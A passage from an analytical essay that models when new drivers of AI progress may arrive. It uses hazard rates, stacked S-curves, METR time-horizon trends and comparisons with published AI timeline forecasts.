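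### Whether arrivals can be forecast at all

Genewein and colleagues call it "near impossible" to predict true paradigm shifts and their effects. They count reinforcement learning and longer reasoning as parts of the current paradigm, so the latest driver of AI progress would not have been a paradigm shift by their definition. Their claim also doesn't rule out estimating how often new drivers arrive. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire without knowing which houses will burn because they have records of thousands of fires. Forecasters of AI have only about three arrivals to work from, and even those depend on who draws up the list.

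Runchey raises a different objection in *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, drawing on the physicist Didier Sornette's idea that the largest events in many systems come from distinct mechanisms, such as tipping points, rather than from the tail of the ordinary distribution. If the next great change in AI is of that kind, no curve fitted to the current trend could predict it, and a hazard rate estimated from ordinary advances would also be wrong for it. Runchey asks forecasters to say in advance what would prove them wrong.

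By that standard, the two kinds of hazard model differ sharply. If the hazard is constant at 0.35 a year, there is a 5% chance of no new driver for 8.6 years, so a wait that long would be good evidence against the model. Lindy's law, applied to the nine years since the transformer, gives a 90% chance that the wait will be between about six months and 171 years, so almost no wait that forecasters could observe in their lifetime would count against it.

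Runchey would rather monitor the conditions that make a shift possible, as Sornette's group scans financial markets for early signs of a crash. For AI, one candidate to monitor is the gap between models released with and without reasoning. It could show that the current driver is fading, but not whether another is ready to replace it.

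## A forecast when the next arrival cannot be dated

A stacked S-curve model needs a date for the next driver, and a hazard rate assigns a probability to every possible date. The combined model forecasts a range of outcomes that depends on when the present driver runs out and how soon another replaces it.

### Building the forecast

Suppose the time horizon doubles three times a year, roughly its recent pace, and the present driver has one year left. Starting today, the hazard rate for a successor's arrival is 0.35 per year, which corresponds to a stock of research that doubles every two years. If a successor arrives within the year, it takes over when the present driver runs out, and progress continues at the same pace. If none has arrived by then, progress stops until one does, then resumes at that pace.

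Let T be the number of years until the successor arrives. The number of doublings after three years is

- 9 if T is at most 1
- 12 − 3T if T is between 1 and 3
- 3 if T is at least 3

The chance of no arrival by time t is e^(−0.35t), which is 70.5% after one year, 49.7% after two and 35.0% after three.

| Successor arrives | Chance | Doublings after three years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the first year | 29.5% | 9 |
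| In the second year | 20.8% | 6 to 9 |
| In the third year | 14.7% | 3 to 6 |
| Later | 35.0% | 3 |

A single exponential gives 9 doublings, the best case in the table. The median wait is ln(2)/0.35, or 1.98 years, so the median forecast is 12 − 3 × 1.98, or about 6 doublings. The average is also about 6, but the chance of between 5 and 7 doublings is only 12%, because most of the probability lies at the two ends. From a 16-hour time horizon, 3 doublings lead to about three working weeks, 6 to half a working year and 9 to four working years.

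In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander also expects a successor to keep the old pace, with no long delay while developers scale it up. Developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and they already have the computing power now.

### Changing the assumptions

The table varies the remaining life of the present driver and then the hazard.

| Remaining life | Hazard per year | Chance of 9 doublings | Chance of no successor within three years | Median doublings |
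| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 0.35 | 16% | 35% | 4.6 |
| 1 year | 0.35 | 30% | 35% | 6.1 |
| 2 years | 0.35 | 50% | 35% | 9 |
| 1 year | 0.08 | 8% | 79% | 3 |
| 1 year | 0.19 | 17% | 57% | 3 |
| 1 year | 1.1 | 67% | 4% | 9 |
| 1 year | 2 | 86% | under 1% | 9 |

The median forecast equals the single-exponential forecast whenever the current driver of progress will last longer than the median wait for its successor. With a hazard of 0.35 per year, the median wait is just under two years, so two more years of the current driver are just enough.

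Past arrivals hardly narrow the range of plausible hazards. Thomas Kwa's METR note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) lists four things that developers have scaled so far: pretraining, reinforcement learning from human feedback, reinforcement learning for agents, and the computing power models use to answer. If we date the first to OpenAI's GPT-1 in 2018, three arrivals followed in eight years, or 0.375 a year. The 95% interval for that rate is 0.08 to 1.1, which covers nearly the whole table. Judgement doesn't narrow the range much either. In one online discussion, one participant put the chance of a breakthrough that would soon lead to superhuman coders at about 8% a year, and another preferred 0.3% a year for 2025 to 2027.

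The forecast's harshest assumption is that progress stops completely between drivers. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expected a milder slowdown, with growth falling back towards its long-run average as reinforcement learning came to use most of the computing power for training. If progress continues at 1.7 doublings a year between drivers instead of stopping, the worst case rises from 3 doublings to 6.4 and the median from 6.1 to 7.7.

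### What a long trend already includes

The slope of a straight line fitted across several past drivers already reflects the waits between them. Suppose each driver lasts two years at three doublings a year, and the hazard of a successor is 0.35 a year from the day the driver starts. About half the time, the successor isn't ready when the driver runs out, and the average wait is then 2.9 years. The average wait across all drivers is 1.4 years. A full cycle therefore takes 3.4 years and brings 6 doublings, or 1.75 a year.

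Someone who fits a line through many such cycles will forecast 5.3 doublings over three years. A forecaster who uses the stacked model but doesn't know where in the cycle AI is now will get the same average, 5.3. The stacked model improves on the line only with information about the present driver or its successor:

| What the forecaster knows | Average forecast, three years |
| --- | --- |
| Only the long-run pattern | 5.3 doublings |
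| The present driver has just started | 7.7 |
| It has one year left and no successor has arrived | 6.0 |
| It has just run out and no successor has arrived | 3.2 |

Nobody knows how long the driver will last, but knowing that it had exactly one year left would change the forecast by only 0.7 of a doubling. The period used to fit the trend line matters far more. METR's doubling time of 196 days for the whole series gives 5.6 doublings over three years, while its doubling time of 89 days since 2024 gives 12.3. The longer line is the safer guide only if it covers enough drivers, and enough waits between them, to represent the future, and AI's record contains very few.

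### Scoring the forecasts

How well the stacked model scores depends on the scoring rule. Squared error scores a single predicted number, and the distribution's average has the lowest expected squared error, so any straight line with the same average scores equally well. The log score applies to the whole distribution. It is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so in base 2, a score one point lower means half the probability.

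The table compares three forecasts for the original example, assuming the stacked model is true. The second is a line surrounded by a normal distribution with the stacked model's average and standard deviation (6.0 and 2.6 doublings). The third extends the recent trend to 9 doublings, with a standard deviation of 1 doubling.

| Doublings after three years | Stacked model | Line with the same average and spread | Recent trend, narrow range |
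| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 4 | 39% | 23% | about 0% |
| 4 to 6 | 10% | 28% | 0.1% |
| 6 to 8 | 13% | 28% | 16% |
| 8 or more | 37% | 22% | 84% |
| Expected squared error | 6.9 | 6.9 | 16.1 |
| Expected log score | −1.8 | −2.1 | −10.0 |

The first two forecasts tie on squared error, but the line puts more than half its probability on middling outcomes that rarely happen. The stacked model's advantage of 0.3 in log score means it gives, on average, 24% more probability to the actual outcome. That gain is real but hard to demonstrate, because it would take about 14 independent outcomes to favour the stacked model by 20 to 1, or 42 years of three-year forecasts for a single series.

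The narrow forecast around the recent trend does best if the trend holds, scoring −0.2 against the stacked model's −1.4. If progress stalls below 4 doublings, the narrow forecast scores about −22 and the stacked model −1.3. Most of the benefit of thinking about drivers therefore comes from allowing for a stall, which a forecaster can also do by widening the range around a straight-line trend.

### Signs that a driver is near its limit

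Limits on computing power are the easiest to date. *The case for AGI by 2030*, a forum article, argues that investment in computing power and research cannot keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030. A commenter under *A bear case*, a LessWrong post, also expects extra funding to stop driving growth around 2030, after which computing power would grow only as fast as chips improve. The commenter thinks even much greater commercial success would not delay this by much, because faster scaling costs exponentially more.

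*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) connects this limit to capabilities by arguing that halving the growth rate of computing power would halve the growth rate of the time horizon. Kwa assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and about twofold from 2030. If the two growth rates stay proportional, that change would slow the time horizon's growth from three doublings a year to 2.2. It would come too late to affect most of a three-year forecast made in 2026, and growth would continue after it.

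The limit on reinforcement learning is closer but harder to date, because developers seldom disclose what share of their computing power it uses. If the share is 10% and grows 2.5-fold a year, it reaches half in 21 months, but if it is already 25%, it reaches half in nine. Anyone outside the company could easily misjudge the share by that much, which would shift the forecast by a year.

Several forecasters mistimed the slowdown. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the data were consistent with a one-off jump when OpenAI released o3 in April, followed by growth near the historical rate. He forecast a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years. A commenter under *METR time horizons now 10x year* also saw a return to the earlier slope after o3 in METR's chart of horizons at 80% reliability, and gave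 the same reason as Kokotajlo. In December 2025, Kokotajlo expected the slowdown to start "about now". The next models stayed on the fast trend. All three forecasters had a sensible mechanism for a slowdown, but it didn't determine when the slowdown would start.

Data could also run short. The AI Futures model assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague, thinks that modelling data separately would lengthen timelines a little, especially if developers can't rely fully on AI-generated text.

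### What was public before o1-preview

A successor can also give early signs. The ideas behind o1-preview were public for almost three years before OpenAI released it in September 2024:

- October 2021: OpenAI researchers trained a second model to pick the best of many attempted solutions to school mathematics problems. This helped about as much as making the original model 30 times larger.
- January 2022: Google researchers showed that prompting a large model with worked examples of step-by-step reasoning greatly improved its answers.
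- March 2022: Researchers at Stanford and Google published STaR, a method that trains a model on its own written reasoning when it leads to a correct answer.
- May 2023: OpenAI researchers reported better results in mathematics from rewarding each correct step instead of only the final answer.
- November 2023 and July 2024: Reuters reported on OpenAI projects called Q* and Strawberry, both connected with reasoning.

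At least one forecaster recognized early that encouraging models to write out more intermediate reasoning would be a major step. *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon*, a 2022 forum post, called this obvious and left out details because of safety concerns.

Someone following this work could have named the next driver, but not its date or size. The early results were mostly on mathematics problems with known answers, and many other ideas looked promising at the time. To see how much early results should change a forecast, suppose a new driver has a 30% chance of arriving within a year. Suppose also that early results appear before 90% of such arrivals and in half of the years without one. Seeing early results then raises the chance to 44%, and not seeing them lowers it to 8%, so their absence would change the forecast more.

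There are now candidates for the next arrival. Kokotajlo names continual learning and learning from less data as the two most plausible gaps in current systems. He thinks both could be a few years away but is unsure how much progress researchers have made toward them.

### How long the 2024 break took to show

Once a new driver takes over, forecasters still have to notice the change. Most estimates put the break in METR's time-horizon trend in spring 2024. The LessWrong post *I didn't see any METR graph extrapolations so here* used an automatic search, which placed the break in March for the 50% horizons and April for the 80% horizons. For each forecaster's judgement, the table shows how many record-setting models METR's chart had gained since April 2024.

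| Date | New records | Judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | 6 | Kwa and colleagues: a seven-month doubling time, which "may have accelerated in 2024" |
| August 2025 | 9 | Greenblatt: faster, but perhaps a one-off jump |
| December 2025 | 11 | AI Futures Project: doubling time of 5.5 months |
| April 2026 | at least 12 | AI Futures Project: doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) contains the last revision, made partly because of METR's new task set and measurements of Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which continued the fast trend. Forecasters therefore took about two years to adopt the faster rate, even though METR had suspected it after six records. In January 2026, METR still described the growth it had measured during 2025 as consistent with historical trends, in the same update that showed much faster growth since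 2024.

Given the noise, we would expect a delay of about six records. Suppose a new record comes every two months, horizons scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of one doubling, and the pace rises from 1.7 doublings a year to 3. Even if forecasters knew the old trend exactly, the departure from it would reach two standard errors only at the sixth record, after a year. Detecting the change sooner is possible but produces many false alarms, as with Ho and colleagues' procedure.

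A stall would be a bigger change, from 3 doublings a year to none, so the same calculation gives four releases, or eight months. By then the horizon would be two doublings below the trend. But few models set records during a stall, so a chart of record-setters would mostly stop gaining points. Forecasters would also need to measure models that don't set records.

Forecasts can also change after only a few model releases. After GPT-5, Greenblatt cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%. He later raised it to just under 30% in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, because he had underestimated how much it helps AIs to be able to check some of their own work. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) describes publishing an explanation of why forecasts were lengthening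 just as the situation changed.

Forecasters can decide in advance what would change their forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models, recommends monitoring that can detect sudden changes, with explicit triggers for reassessment. Its examples are AI completing software projects that take several weeks on its own and AI automating more than half of AI research, which would both signal faster progress. A forecaster using a stacked model would also want a trigger for a stall, such as four leading models in a row failing to beat the record.

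### Breakthroughs in published timeline models

The best-known models of when AI will automate AI research mostly have no term for the arrival of a new driver. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), written for the scenario *AI 2027*, came closest to including one. It forecasts when a superhuman coder will arrive, meaning an AI that matches a leading company's best engineer at any coding task while being much faster and cheaper. Its second method uses a logistic curve to project when AI will saturate RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, then adds the time needed to close each remaining gap, such as handling large codebases or working without outside feedback.

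One of the gaps covers unknown unknowns. Lifland gave it a median of 5.5 months, with an 80% interval of 1 to 30 months, at the 2024 pace of progress. A hazard of 0.35 per year gives a median wait of 24 months, with an 80% interval of 4 to 79. The chance of needing more than three years is about 8% under Lifland's distribution and 35% under the hazard. The two don't measure quite the same thing, because Lifland's gap need not involve a new driver. But if a forecast treats a breakthrough as one more gap of a few months, the breakthrough can delay it only modestly.

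Their other method extends the time-horizon trend. Lifland gave a 10% probability to a version in which each doubling takes 10% longer than the last. Starting from three doublings a year, that version reaches 6.7 doublings after three years, close to the stacked model's median. Its slowdown is steady, so it can't produce a stall followed by a recovery.

The AI Futures Project's later model also extrapolates METR's trend, but allows for changes in computing power, the research workforce and AI's help with research. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wondered whether the model should include a yearly chance that a new paradigm changes the slope. Instead, he and Lifland adjusted the results by hand. Lifland moved his median for an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff, from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to account for unknown errors in the model and possible data shortages.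 Kokotajlo moved his from 2029 to 2030.

He also argues that current methods could automate most AI research, and that paradigm shifts would follow soon afterwards. In the combined forecast, the hazard would jump once AI reached a certain level. This helps only if the present driver lasts long enough for AI to reach that level. If the driver had one year and three doublings left, AI could not reach a threshold four doublings away until a successor arrived by other means.

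In a mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project added two more ways to estimate the date, one based on how much AI speeds up coders and the other on AI companies' revenue. It also made all its forecasts conditional on the fastest technically feasible progress. All three methods gave similar dates, but this is limited evidence against a stall because each extrapolates a recent trend that would slow if its driver ran out. Brendan Halstead, a co-author, found the model too confident and cut the probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. These cuts imply a chance of about one in eight that something outside the model prevents an Automated Coder from arriving by those dates.

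Kwa's simpler model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model, and gives a median date of mid-2032 for 99% automation of AI research. It assumes that the efficiency of AI software grows smoothly with research, so any breakthroughs are averaged into that growth. Kwa writes that reasonable models will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress "hits a wall" or someone deliberately slows it. He describes a wall as a situation in which growth in computing power and staff slows around 2030, no new architecture appears, and laboratories find nothing else worth scaling. He thinks finding one or two more things to scale could be enough to avoid it.

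Kwa gives no probability for a wall, but one can be calculated for its last two conditions from a hazard rate. The chance that no new driver arrives in the six years to 2032 is 12% at a hazard of 0.35 per year and 32% at 0.19. Neither figure has been tested, and Kwa thinks his own model probably can't be tested on data from before 2026, because AI did so little of the research then.
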